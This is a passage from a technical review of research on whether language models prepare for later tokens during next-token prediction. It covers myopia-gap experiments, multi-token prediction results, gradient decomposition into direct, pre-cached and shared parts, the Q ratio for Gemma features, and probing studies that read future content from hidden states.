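Nearly all the growth comes from the extra computation, while the benefit of separation stays at about 0.02. In a different control, later positions can read both columns at any distance. The separated design beat this control by 0.008 at the smallest size and by 0.019 to 0.025 at the larger sizes, which suggests some growth from the smallest size to the next but no steady rise after that. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so differences of a few thousandths may not mean much.

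Even a clear rise would have shown that storing and predicting compete more in larger models, not that larger models prepare more. In all of these designs, later losses still train what earlier positions store. So pre-caching could grow with size while the benefit of separation stays flat, if larger models have enough spare capacity to prepare for later tokens without making the next prediction worse.

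## Whether preparing for later tokens costs accuracy on the next one

A standard transformer uses each hidden state both to predict the next token and to store information for later positions. If these two uses need different features, the features compete for the same limited space and layers, and a model that prepares more for later tokens may predict the next one less accurately. This tradeoff matters for scale because training can add preparation more easily when it reduces next-token accuracy only a little than when it reduces it a lot.

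### The small cost in GPT-2

The local myopia bonus measures how much next-token accuracy a trained model loses by preparing for later tokens. Wu and colleagues found a bonus of only 0.02 for GPT-2 small, which means that a model that did not prepare for later tokens typically gave the correct token about 2% more probability. GPT-2 small therefore seems to prepare using capacity that predicting the next token would leave unused, or mostly through features that help predict both the next token and later ones.

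The sequences had only 64 tokens, though, and a model that reads thousands of tokens has more to store. Wu and colleagues also did not estimate the bonus for the Pythia models, so their results don't show whether it changes with model size.

### Giving each job its own column

Monea and colleagues call the idea that preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next one the state-prediction separation hypothesis. They tested it with the two-column design described in the last section. The extra column processes a learned marker inserted after every token and makes the prediction, and training applies the loss only there. Both columns use the same weights, so the design adds almost no parameters, but it nearly doubles the computation per token in the larger models.

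The separated design had about 0.02 lower loss at every size than the control with equal computation, whose extra column both predicts and stores. Monea and colleagues repeated the comparison at 131 million parameters with three random seeds and half the usual training data. The advantage averaged 0.015 and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Accuracy on five benchmarks looks less flat:

| Parameters | Computation relative to standard | Accuracy gain over standard (points) | Accuracy gain over the control (points) |
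|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 1.72× | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 131 million | 1.83× | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 379 million | 1.92× | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 831 million | 1.96× | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.97× | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The rise in the last column is weak evidence that the conflict grows with model size, because the same improvement in loss raises accuracy more in a larger model. Between the two smallest standard models, accuracy rose by about 18 points for each unit that loss fell, and between the two largest by about 39. An advantage of 0.02 in loss should therefore add about 0.4 points of accuracy at the small end and 0.8 at the large end. This accounts for a good part of the rise, and the rest could be noise, since each figure comes from one training run.

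Loss on unfamiliar text is also ambiguous. The largest model had the largest advantage over the control, averaging 0.095 across four collections, but most of that came from one collection of books. On the other three, the advantage stayed between 0.035 and 0.046 in models with at least 131 million parameters.

Even if the difference in loss stays at 0.02, the conflict grows with scale when measured by how many extra parameters a model would need to lower its loss by that amount. Based on how fast the standard models improved with size, a 53-million-parameter model would need about 8% more parameters, and an 831-million-parameter model about 20% more. The second figure is inflated, however, because the largest model had relatively little training data.

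Another test by Monea and colleagues suggests the opposite. They let trained models read long-term stored states only from the last 64 tokens and measured how much the loss rose. Late in a document, the loss rose about twice as much in the smallest separated model as in its control, but only about 1.3 times as much in the largest. As models grow, a shared column apparently comes closer to a dedicated one at storing useful information.

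At equal training compute, the standard design was better by 0.045 at the smallest budget compared. The separated design overtook it at 2.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and led by 0.020 at the largest budget. This is weaker evidence of a growing conflict than it may seem, because the largest standard model was already the best of the standard models at about half the crossover budget, and a larger one might have kept the lead for longer.

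Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, used probes to examine such separated models. The previous token's identity could be read from the storing column through its final layer, but the predicting column lost it in later layers as the next-token probabilities formed. This illustrates the conflict, because an induction head later needs the previous token's identity. Kim also designed a version in which every predicting layer reads the final stored state. With parameters and computation matched, it beat the standard transformer by 0.042 to 0.079 at four sizes up to 327 million parameters, so extra computation can't explain the whole benefit of separate columns.

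### Training a model to predict several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction leaves the hidden state with both jobs and raises the demand for one of them. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, attached several output heads to a shared stack of layers, the trunk. From the same hidden state, the first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. For n heads, the loss is

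Lₙ = −Σₜ Σᵢ log P(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ), with i running from 1 to n

After training, the model can write text with the first head alone. The extra heads affect that text only through the trunk, which had to learn to carry information about all n tokens.

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code. The table shows the percentage of short programming problems from two benchmarks that each model solved in one attempt.

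| Parameters | MBPP, one token | MBPP, four tokens | HumanEval, one token | HumanEval, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

Predicting four tokens harmed the two smallest models and helped most of the larger ones. On MBPP, the smallest model solved 44% fewer problems and the largest 17% more.

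Some of this change may come from how the comparison held the number of parameters constant. Each extra head is a transformer layer, so one layer was removed from the trunk for each head added. The next-token prediction in the four-token models therefore passes through three fewer layers. Small models usually have fewer layers to begin with, so losing three probably harms them more, regardless of any effect from anticipating later tokens.

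The benefit also depended on the type of text. At 7 billion parameters, two-token training made no difference on standard multiple-choice language benchmarks and four-token training did slightly worse, while both improved summaries. The benefit was much larger for a model that read code byte by byte. Training it to predict eight bytes at once raised its MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%, perhaps because the next byte is so often obvious that training on the next byte alone rewards very little lookahead.

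### Later tests on ordinary text

On other data, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* found that the advantage of predicting ahead fell between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models don't simply benefit more from it. The paper compares next-token and four-token training on educational web pages, with further training on mathematics and code for the last four tests below. The figures are the four-token model's score minus the next-token model's, in percentage points.

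| Test | 1.8 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | −1.7 | −2.8 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest ending) | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Average of nine language benchmarks | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.7 | −2.5 |
| HumanEval, 16 attempts | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| MBPP, 16 attempts | +3.0 | +1.0 |

Six of the seven differences became less favorable to four-token training as the models grew. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained on about a quarter as much text per parameter as the smaller ones, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size either. But it suggests that the earlier pattern is specific to code or to the training setup rather than general.

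The same paper gives evidence that learning about later tokens need not harm next-token prediction. It replaces the exact targets with an easier one, ranking the vocabulary by how soon each token will appear. This requires only one extra output layer, so the trunk keeps its full depth. At 7 billion parameters, the ranking model got 57.0% on LAMBADA, against 55.9% for ordinary training and 53.1% for exact four-token prediction. Multi-token prediction may therefore lose accuracy largely because it requires the exact token at each distance, which is often impossible to know.

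Results at about 1 billion parameters vary with the method and the test. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean and English model, found that multi-token training lowered average performance by about two points. Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, found that it raised the HumanEval score slightly, from 8.8% to 9.2%. Their own method, which predicts future hidden states instead of tokens, at two time scales, reached 11.3%.

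### Measuring the price of anticipation

Benchmark scores mix the benefit of looking ahead with its cost. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, measured the two separately in models of 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on each finished model's last hidden state to predict tokens at various distances, and defined

anticipation cost = increase in next-token loss ÷ gain in accuracy on later tokens

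Both changes are relative to a model with ordinary training. A high cost means the model lost a lot of next-token accuracy and gained little information about later tokens.

The paper's own method, LightMTP, adds a small head that predicts the hidden states the model will compute at later positions, two-thirds of the way up its layers. One version predicts only the state four tokens ahead, and another predicts the states at each of the next four positions. Neither has to predict the later tokens themselves, and the head increases the parameter count by at most 1%.

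Czinczoll and colleagues left the path to the next-token prediction unchanged for every method, so none was missing layers, as happened in earlier comparisons. The loss increases below are in bits per byte, calculated from their reported perplexities.

| Training method | Extra training text | Increase in next-token loss | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | None | 0 | 43.6 |
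| Four tokens, transformer-layer heads | 12% | 0.025 | 42.1 |
| Four tokens, linear heads | 21% | 0.013 | 42.8 |
| Four tokens, DeepSeek-style chained heads | 14% | 0.066 | 35.7 |
| LightMTP, one later state | Under 1% | 0.001 | 43.3 |
| LightMTP, four later states | 2% | Under 0.001 | 43.2 |

At a typical four to five bytes per token, the increase of 0.025 is about 0.07 to 0.09 in the per-token units of the GPT-2 experiments. That is several times GPT-2's local bonus, in a model more than ten times as large. But the bonus measures how much next-token accuracy GPT-2 loses to the preparation it learns in ordinary training, while the increase measures the loss from additional anticipation that the researchers forced on the larger model. Ordinary training would tend to stop before preparation reduced accuracy this much.

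The exact-token methods generally made later tokens easier to decode but the next token harder to predict. LightMTP made later tokens easier to decode with almost no harm to next-token prediction. When Czinczoll and colleagues added a term that pushed the target states at different positions apart, anticipation improved further, but the loss rose by 0.005 to 0.009 bits per byte. They conclude that, at this model scale, more anticipation eventually makes next-token prediction worse.

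The anticipation cost is a ratio, so it can be high even when next-token loss barely rises. It was about a hundred times as high for the DeepSeek-style method and for one called Future Summaries as for the best version of LightMTP. But Future Summaries raised next-token loss by only about 0.002 bits per byte, so its high ratio must come mainly from a tiny gain in anticipation. The DeepSeek-style result also varied greatly between runs, and it came from training that put more weight on later tokens than DeepSeek did for its own models.

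The paper does not show how the drop in next-token accuracy changes with model size. Czinczoll and colleagues also trained smaller models, but methods with bigger heads got more training text, and the difference was greatest in the smallest models. At 12 layers, the linear-head model trained on 69% more text than the ordinary one. The exact-token methods beat ordinary training at that size, but the researchers attribute this mostly to the extra text.

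### Spare capacity or unlearned lookahead

If the benefit of multi-token training does grow with model size, as it did on code, one explanation is that a small model needs all its capacity to predict the next token. Training it to predict later tokens too would displace useful features, while a larger model has room for both tasks. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) supports this explanation with GPT-2 models trained on text from an artificial grammar. Training them to predict groups of three tokens, of which they kept only the first when generating text, helped the larger models and harmed the smaller ones.

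Predicting ahead may also be easier for larger models. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) tested how well models with ordinary next-token training could predict the token after next, by summing over the possible next tokens. Larger models were more accurate, which the paper attributes to the fact that they concentrate probability on fewer continuations. Because this calculation uses the model's predictions after each possible next token, it does not show that any single hidden state already contained the prediction for the token after next.

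The other explanation is that larger models could learn more lookahead than ordinary training teaches them, and the extra heads supply the missing training signal. If so, the benefit should shrink once ordinary training has taught the same skills. Gloeckle and colleagues found several cases of this. At 7 billion parameters, the gain on MBPP fell from 3.8 to 2.4 points when they trained on five times as many tokens. On school mathematics, two-token training helped after 200 billion tokens but hurt after 500 billion.

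Their clearest case involves induction, where the benefit of two-token training fell as models grew. They trained models on children's stories and tested whether the models could complete invented two-token names that had appeared earlier in the text. Two-token training helped greatly up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage had disappeared by 100 million. The larger models had learned to store the necessary information from next-token training alone. If ordinary training leaves more lookahead unlearned in large models, that lookahead must be harder to learn than the kind this task requires.

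Larger models may benefit more from multi-token training because they have spare capacity, which would let them prepare more for later tokens without predicting the next one less well. But the training may instead teach them lookahead that ordinary large models lack. A growing benefit is therefore not evidence that ordinary models look further ahead as they grow.

Gloeckle and colleagues also suggest that multi-token training might help partly because it makes the model concentrate on important next tokens. When a text reaches a hard choice, the tokens after it are also hard to predict from before it, so the choice affects several terms of the multi-token loss. By their count, such a choice gets a weight of n(n+1)/2, where n is the number of tokens predicted at once, while an inconsequential token gets a weight of n. When n is 4, the weights are 10 and 4.

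Researchers could test whether capacity, unlearned lookahead, or both matter by adding heads to models of several sizes without removing layers, and training every model on the same amount of text per parameter. The loss in next-token accuracy should shrink with model size if capacity matters, and the benefit of the added heads should shrink with longer training if unlearned lookahead matters.

### Why the cost does not reveal the share of computation

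These numbers don't measure what share of a model's computation serves later tokens. A model with many idle units could use a third of them to store information for later tokens without losing accuracy on the next one, while another model could lose accuracy by storing a single feature that displaces something useful. GPT-2's bonus of 0.02 is compatible with a large share of preparation that interferes little with next-token prediction, or a small share that interferes moderately.

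Monea and colleagues chose to divide the separated architecture's computation about equally between storing and predicting, so that split doesn't show how a standard transformer would divide its work. Kim identified attention heads in the storing column that record the previous token, and removing them harmed retrieval more than it harmed other predictions. In a standard transformer, the same head can do both jobs at once, so even a complete count of useful heads would not give the share of computation devoted to each. Estimating that share would require tracing individual features back to the losses that trained them.

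## Tracing individual features to the losses that created them

Rofin and colleagues developed a way to trace single features back to the losses that trained them. They define a feature as a direction w in a hidden state. Its value is the dot product w·r, where r is the hidden state at one position and layer. They call a feature useless for the next token if a perfect next-token predictor would not need it. In a board game, a feature that represents a piece is useless in this sense if the piece affects none of the legal next moves, although the piece may matter a few moves later.

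### Splitting the gradient at one hidden state

The method fixes one hidden state, at position i and layer k, and sorts the training signal by whether it passes through that state. Let Lⱼ be the next-token loss at position j. Let L̄ⱼ be the same loss with the chosen hidden state detached, so that no backward signal can pass through it. The gradient then has three parts:

direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇L̄ᵢ

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇L̄ⱼ), over all j > i

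shared = Σ ∇L̄ⱼ, over all j

The detached terms cancel when the three parts are added, which leaves the ordinary gradient.

Suppose we choose the hidden state at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower sentence, and it contains "Paris". The direct part is the signal from predicting the next token, "is". The pre-cached part comes from later losses, such as the one at "of", that reach back to this hidden state through attention. The shared part is the signal that changes the weights by any other route. It includes circuit sharing, in which the model looks up the city at "Tower" only because the same lookup helped to predict the next token elsewhere. A feature can therefore appear where it doesn't help predict the next token without having been pre-cached.

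However, "shared" covers more than by-products of next-token prediction. Suppose the model learns to store a feature at one position because doing so lowers the loss at later positions, and the same weights then compute the feature at a second position. That training signal counts as pre-cached in an analysis of the first position but as shared in an analysis of the second. A feature with a large shared part may therefore still have arisen from pre-caching at another position.

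The direct part also covers more than the diagonal of the triangular array described earlier. Some of the signal from the loss at position i passes through the chosen hidden state to earlier positions, where it reinforces storing the information used to compute the feature. That portion counts as off-diagonal in the array.

### Adding up each part's influence over training

To measure how much each part contributed to a feature, Rofin and colleagues compare the model during training with the finished model. If θ stands for the current weights and θ* for the final ones, the mismatch is

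R = ½ (w·r(θ) − w·r(θ*))²

The influence of a gradient part G is the slope of R in the direction of G, which equals the dot product ∇R·G. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part brings the feature closer to its final form. For small steps of size η,

mismatch before training ≈ η × (total direct + total pre-cached + total shared influence)

where each total runs over all training steps. For example, a feature that starts at 0 and ends at 1 has an initial mismatch of 0.5. Training might remove 0.1 of this through the direct part, 0.3 through the pre-cached part and 0.1 through the shared part.

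This requires training the model twice. The researchers use the final weights from the first run to train linear probes, which find the direction w for each feature. They then repeat the run exactly, with the same starting weights and order of examples, and record the influences. They also adapt the calculation to Adam, which steps along a running average of past gradients, scaled by their recent size. Each of the three parts gets its own running average but the same scaling, so they still add up to the actual step.

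Rofin and colleagues also remove parts of the training signal and see what the model fails to learn. Myopic training removes the pre-cached part. To remove circuit sharing, they use one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it. The second set can still read the keys and values that the first set stored, so later losses can train the first set to prepare for later positions unless training is also myopic.

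### Majority and Conditioned Majority

Two artificial tasks show what each part contributes. In both, the first ten tokens are random draws from a vocabulary of three, so no feature can help predict them. In Majority, each of the next ten tokens is the most frequent token from the first ten, or a random draw from those that tie. In Conditioned Majority, each is the token that most often came right after A.

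A single attention head can solve Majority by averaging over the earlier tokens. Conditioned Majority needs two steps, much like an induction head. The first layer marks each token that follows an A, and the second layer counts the marked tokens. During the first half, the next token is random, so the mark doesn't help predict it, and only later losses train the model to make the mark there.

Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer models with ten random seeds. The table shows how accurately the models predicted the first token of the second half. "Tied" models use the same weights at every position.

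| Task | Vanilla, tied | Vanilla, untied | Myopic, tied | Myopic, untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The myopic models failed only on the task that needs a stored mark. Their accuracy of 0.76 is also less impressive than it looks. The first half contains only about three A's, so ties for the most common follower are frequent and a guess is often right.

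Circuit sharing also occurs in Majority. During the first half, the identity of the most frequent token so far doesn't help with the next prediction. Probes read it better from the tied myopic models than from the untied ones, although training rewarded neither kind for storing it for later. The tied models had learned to compute it for the second half, and the same weights also computed it in the first half. In the vanilla models, the feature's influence was mostly shared until the tenth token, where it first helps with the next prediction.

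The results for Conditioned Majority were less clear. In the untied vanilla model, the pre-cached part created the mark, as expected. In the tied vanilla model, no part clearly dominated, and probes read the mark less well. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared signal from the second half led this model to a less robust shortcut instead of the two-step solution.

### Useful and useless squares in Othello

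In Othello, players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's. Earlier researchers trained transformers on lists of legal moves and could read the whole board from the hidden states. Others later found that such models confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues explain both findings by distinguishing useful squares from useless ones. A square is useful at a given moment if flipping its piece would change the set of legal moves.

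They trained a six-layer model on 5.12 million random games. Probes decoded useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. The influences, given here as 95% confidence intervals, suggest why.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
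| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the pre-caching and shared influences are both positive, so the model still learns these squares, though less well than useful ones. Pre-caching seems to be the smaller influence, with its interval centred on about 1.8, against about 6.4 for the shared influence. If we treated every useless square that a probe can decode as evidence of preparation, we would overstate pre-caching several times over.

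The myopic model complicates this, because removing such a small influence did a lot of damage. Its training was unstable, it never matched the vanilla model's performance, and probes read the board from it much less well. One possible explanation is that much of the shared influence began as pre-caching at other positions, which myopic training also removes. Removing a signal also changes the whole course of training, so the damage need not be proportional to the signal's measured share.

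All these results come from one training run, so the intervals cannot reflect variation between runs. The influences also varied a lot with the stage of the game. Direct influence seemed to matter less relative to pre-caching as games went on, but Rofin and colleagues consider this trend too noisy to rely on.

### Syntax and story position in TinyStories

Rofin and colleagues looked for the features responsible for the sharp rise in loss that myopic training caused on the children's stories. They tested the ten most common parts of speech, the ten most common grammatical roles, and one feature unrelated to grammar, a token's relative position in the original story, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The models received only 64-token excerpts that began at random points, so they had to infer this position from the content.

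Grammatical features did not need pre-caching. Probes recovered them about equally well from myopic and vanilla models, and direct influence was clearly larger than pre-cached influence in all four layers. They therefore look like breadcrumbs, which makes sense because a word's part of speech helps a lot in predicting the next word.

For story position, by contrast, direct influence was larger in the first layer, pre-cached influence was larger in the second and third, and direct influence was slightly larger again in the fourth. The pre-cached influence appeared partway through training, which Rofin and colleagues interpret as a sign that a circuit involving the feature was forming. The model plausibly stores position because a single word reveals little about how far along a story is, so it does better if it accumulates clues and passes them on.

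Story position alone is unlikely to explain the large rise in loss under myopic training. The features that matter most are probably ones that Rofin and colleagues did not test, such as those that let a model repeat a character's name.

### The ratio Q for a finished model

Repeating the training of a large model while splitting every gradient would be far too expensive. Rofin and colleagues therefore derived an approximation that needs only the finished model. They remove a feature at one position and measure how much the predictions change there and at later positions. For each prediction, the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

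d = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / P′(x)], over all possible tokens x

where P is the model's normal prediction and P′ is its prediction without the feature. If d₁ is the change in the prediction of the next token, and d₂, d₃ and so on are the changes for the tokens after it,

Q = (d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + …) / d₁

A feature with high Q mostly affects later predictions, and one with low Q mostly affects the next.

Earlier work had already measured features' effects on later tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes removing features from GPT-2 small and recording the changes over 16 tokens. But that experiment combined the effects on the next token with those on later tokens, to find out how many possible tokens a feature affects.

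Rofin and colleagues argue that Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. Both kinds of signal reach the weights through the same hidden state, so they differ in how strongly each loss depends on that state. Removing the feature shows this dependence, because any loss that relies on the feature rises. If the feature vanished from the finished model, Q would indicate roughly whether later losses or the next-token loss would push the model to restore it.

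The argument is approximate. It assumes that the model predicts the text perfectly, treats removing a feature as a small change, and moves a matrix outside a dot product as if it were a single number. The last step is valid only if the weight changes that strengthen the feature leave the rest of the hidden state alone, which is unlikely to hold exactly in a real network.

Q also leaves out the shared part. It describes what training would reinforce near the finished model and cannot show which losses created the feature. A model might learn a feature through circuit sharing and only later use it for preparation. Q would then be high even though pre-caching did not create the feature. To test how much this matters, researchers could calculate Q for the small models, where they can measure the influences throughout training.

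### Code at both extremes in Gemma 2 2B

Rofin and colleagues calculated Q for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. To find its features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Theirs covers layer 15 of 26 and lists 16,384 directions. In several passages, they removed each feature at the token where it was most active and tracked the effects over the next ten tokens. After they dropped features with very little effect on any prediction, 14,565 remained.

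The values of Q covered a very wide range. The feature descriptions below paraphrase those that GPT-4o mini generated from passages in which each feature is active.

| Q | Feature |
|---|---|
| 13,711 | Programming terms for classes and methods |
| 3,309 | Code structure and control flow |
| 757 | Colons or punctuation marks |
| 0.93 | Activities that people carried out or witnessed |
| 0.23 | Events or gatherings |
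| 0.011 | The article "An" |
| 0.006 | French pronouns and verb forms |
| 0.002 | Web-page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets |

Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were common at both extremes. Rofin and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to each group and found a spread parameter σ of 1.63 for these formal features and 1.23 for the rest. A feature one standard deviation above the median on the log scale therefore has a Q about 5.1 times the median among formal features and 3.4 times the median among the others.

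They connect the high values to the demands of formal languages, where a model has to keep track of open brackets and nested blocks. A steering experiment gave this explanation some support. When they added a high-Q feature's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote text from scratch, the model produced more code and punctuation than average. Low-Q features had no such effect.

The predictability of code may also explain part of the pattern. Because Q is a ratio, it becomes huge when d₁ is close to zero. If the later changes added up to 1, a Q of 13,711 would require a d₁ of about 0.00007. Code contains many points where the next token is almost certain, and removing one feature there will barely change the prediction. Averaging Q over several passages makes this worse, since one passage with a tiny d₁ can dominate the average. Some features at the top may have ordinary effects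 on later tokens and rank high only because they are active where the next token is obvious.

### Do the Gemma results favour breadcrumbs?

If pre-caching explains why researchers can decode future tokens from hidden states, the features that matter most for decoding should tend to have high Q. To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps that take a single hidden state from Gemma and predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one. They calculated how closely each feature's direction lines up with the directions each map mainly uses.

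The correlation with Q was negative at every distance, meaning that high-Q features contribute less to decoding future tokens than features that mostly serve the next prediction. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. They conclude that lookahead arises because predictions at different positions need similar features, not because of implicit planning.

This conclusion is reasonable for one kind of lookahead, in which upcoming tokens can be decoded from a model's hidden states. A feature for the topic of a sentence, for example, helps to predict the next word and several after it. Monea and colleagues describe the growth of pre-caching in Pythia as consistent with evidence that hidden states encode upcoming tokens. But the Gemma correlation suggests that being able to decode upcoming tokens is poor evidence for pre-caching.

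The conclusion does not extend to pre-caching itself, because a stored feature, such as a record of an open bracket, need not indicate which tokens will come next. A model can therefore do a lot of pre-caching and still show a negative correlation. Rofin and colleagues describe pre-caching and lookahead as separate phenomena in their heading for this experiment, and that description fits the evidence better than the claim about breadcrumbs. The result also doesn't conflict with the myopia gap in the largest Pythia model, which is of similar size, because the gap measures how much preparation of any kind lowers the loss.

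The test could also have missed some connections. A linear map cannot recover information that later layers extract nonlinearly. It also learns from average text, so it may miss features that matter mainly in code, where high Q is most common. Since Q is a ratio, a feature that strongly affects both the next token and later ones has a modest Q, even if it affects later tokens more than any feature at the top of the list does. Correlating the decoder's directions with d₂ + d₃ + … alone would avoid this last problem.

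Planning can also involve features with low Q. The "accountant" feature that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 models helps predict "an" as the next token, so its d₁ would be substantial.

### Comparing Q across a model family

Rofin and colleagues tested only one large model, so their results don't show whether lookahead grows with scale. Nobody appears to have published Q for several sizes of the same model. The closest comparison is by Hanna and Ameisen, who counted features for an upcoming word in Qwen-3 models of five sizes. They looked only for words that their prompts were designed to elicit and did not compare effects on the next token with effects on later ones.

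The sparse autoencoders needed to compare Q across model sizes already exist. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, including some at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. At these depths, the autoencoders have matching numbers of features and matching targets for how many are active at once. Matching the depth matters because later positions can read a hidden state only in the layers above it, so Q probably tends to decrease towards the top of a model.

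Using autoencoders from one source matters at least as much. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of removing features that respond to a single word differed more between families of autoencoders than between model sizes within a family. With one family, the word recovered to within twice its original rank among the model's predictions 96 to 98% of the time, while with two others the damage lasted. Comparing Gemma and Llama models, for example, could therefore measure differences between autoencoders more than differences between models.

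Averaging Q would be a poor way to summarise each model, because a few enormous values would dominate. A better summary would be the share of all measured effects that fall on later tokens:

future share = Σ (d₂ + d₃ + …) / Σ (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …)

Both sums would run over features and over tokens chosen at random from the same texts, so common features would count for more than rare ones. For a single feature, the share is Q / (1 + Q), which lies between 0 and 1. The window would need to be longer than ten tokens if larger models prepare further ahead.

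Even this share could rise with size for reasons other than preparation. Larger models are more often certain of the next token, which would shrink d₁. Comparing positions where the models are about equally certain and removing random directions of the same size for reference would each reduce this bias. A list of fixed length also captures different features in different models. Cho and colleagues found that single-word features made up 0.47% of the list for Gemma 2 2B but only 0.14% for Gemma 2 9B. McDougall and colleagues mention that longer lists split broad features into narrower ones, while shorter lists miss some features entirely. Repeating the measurement with lists of several lengths would show whether the trend depends on list length.

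If the future share rises with model size, features in larger models have relatively more effect on later predictions, but either breadcrumbs or pre-caching could cause this. Comparing pairs of models like the myopic and vanilla versions of Pythia could help separate the two. If the share grew with size in the vanilla models but not in the myopic ones, pre-caching would be the more likely explanation.

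## Reading future content from hidden states in models of different sizes

A probe needs only a trained model and some text, whereas measuring the myopia gap requires retraining a model and measuring Q requires decomposing its features. Researchers have therefore been able to use probes on models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes often recover more about the upcoming text from larger models, but this is not good evidence on its own that lookahead grows with scale, because several other things also make larger models easier to probe.

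### How to train a probe and what to compare it with

A researcher runs the model on many texts and saves the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position in each. Every saved state gets a label, such as the token k places further on. A linear probe converts the state into a probability for each possible label,

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b, while the language model stays fixed. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right on new texts. To probe for a property of a whole response, such as its length, the researcher uses that property as the label.

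An accuracy of 40% could be impressive or worthless, depending on how well one could do without the hidden state. Each of these baselines tests a different innocent explanation for a probe's success:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common label | Some labels are simply frequent |
| Predicting from the last token or two | The future follows from common phrases |
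| A separate program that reads the same text | The visible text gives the answer away |
| The same probe trained on random labels | The probe memorises its training examples |

The comparison with a separate reader is the most demanding, and many studies leave it out. A model computes its hidden states from the visible text alone, so they can't contain anything about later text that the visible text doesn't imply. At best, a probe shows that the model has computed something about the later text and stored it in an accessible form.

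On ordinary text, hidden states seem to hold little accessible information about tokens beyond the next few. *Where's the Plan?* tests linear probes on random passages from the Pile. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from token frequencies, at any layer of the three models tested. But the probes learned from only 1,000 passages, or roughly 100,000 positions, while a linear probe for a model like Qwen3-32B has several hundred million weights. More training data might have let the probes predict further ahead.

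### Future Lens

In an early demonstration, *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover later tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Linear probes matched the model's own prediction for the token after next about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs.

The best method put the hidden state into a new run of the model, at the end of a short prompt trained to bring out later tokens. The model's remaining layers then decoded it. This raised accuracy to over 48%. It worked best with states from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

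The 48% overstates how much the hidden state contained. According to the paper's formulas, the new run also received the correct tokens between the transplanted state and the token it had to predict, so to predict "York" it had both the transplanted state and the word "New". Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average.

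Accuracy was also much higher when GPT-J was confident about its next token. It was 95% where the model gave its top choice a probability above 90%, and 26% where that probability was below 30%. Larger models are confident more often, so the same method would probably score higher on them even if they did no more than smaller models to prepare for later tokens. Pal and colleagues tested only GPT-J.

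### From tokens to paragraphs

A probe's score is easier to interpret if we know how many words of the real future text would be equally informative. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Llama 3.2 3B in *ParaScopes*. They trained a linear map from the hidden states at a paragraph break to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, turned the predicted summary back into text, and measured how similar that text was to what the model had written.

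| Source of the reconstructed paragraph | Similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| Model with no context | 0.20 |
| Model given the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the hidden states | 0.55 |
| Model writing again with the full context | 0.82 |

The hidden states were therefore worth about five tokens of the future. They often revealed the general subject but rarely the details.

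In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, Pochinkov and colleagues found almost nothing about the next paragraph's topic until the paragraph break. Similarity to the new topic averaged 0.12 just before the break and 0.48 at it. The breadcrumbs hypothesis explains this well, because at the break the new topic helps predict the next token.

### Six properties of a whole response

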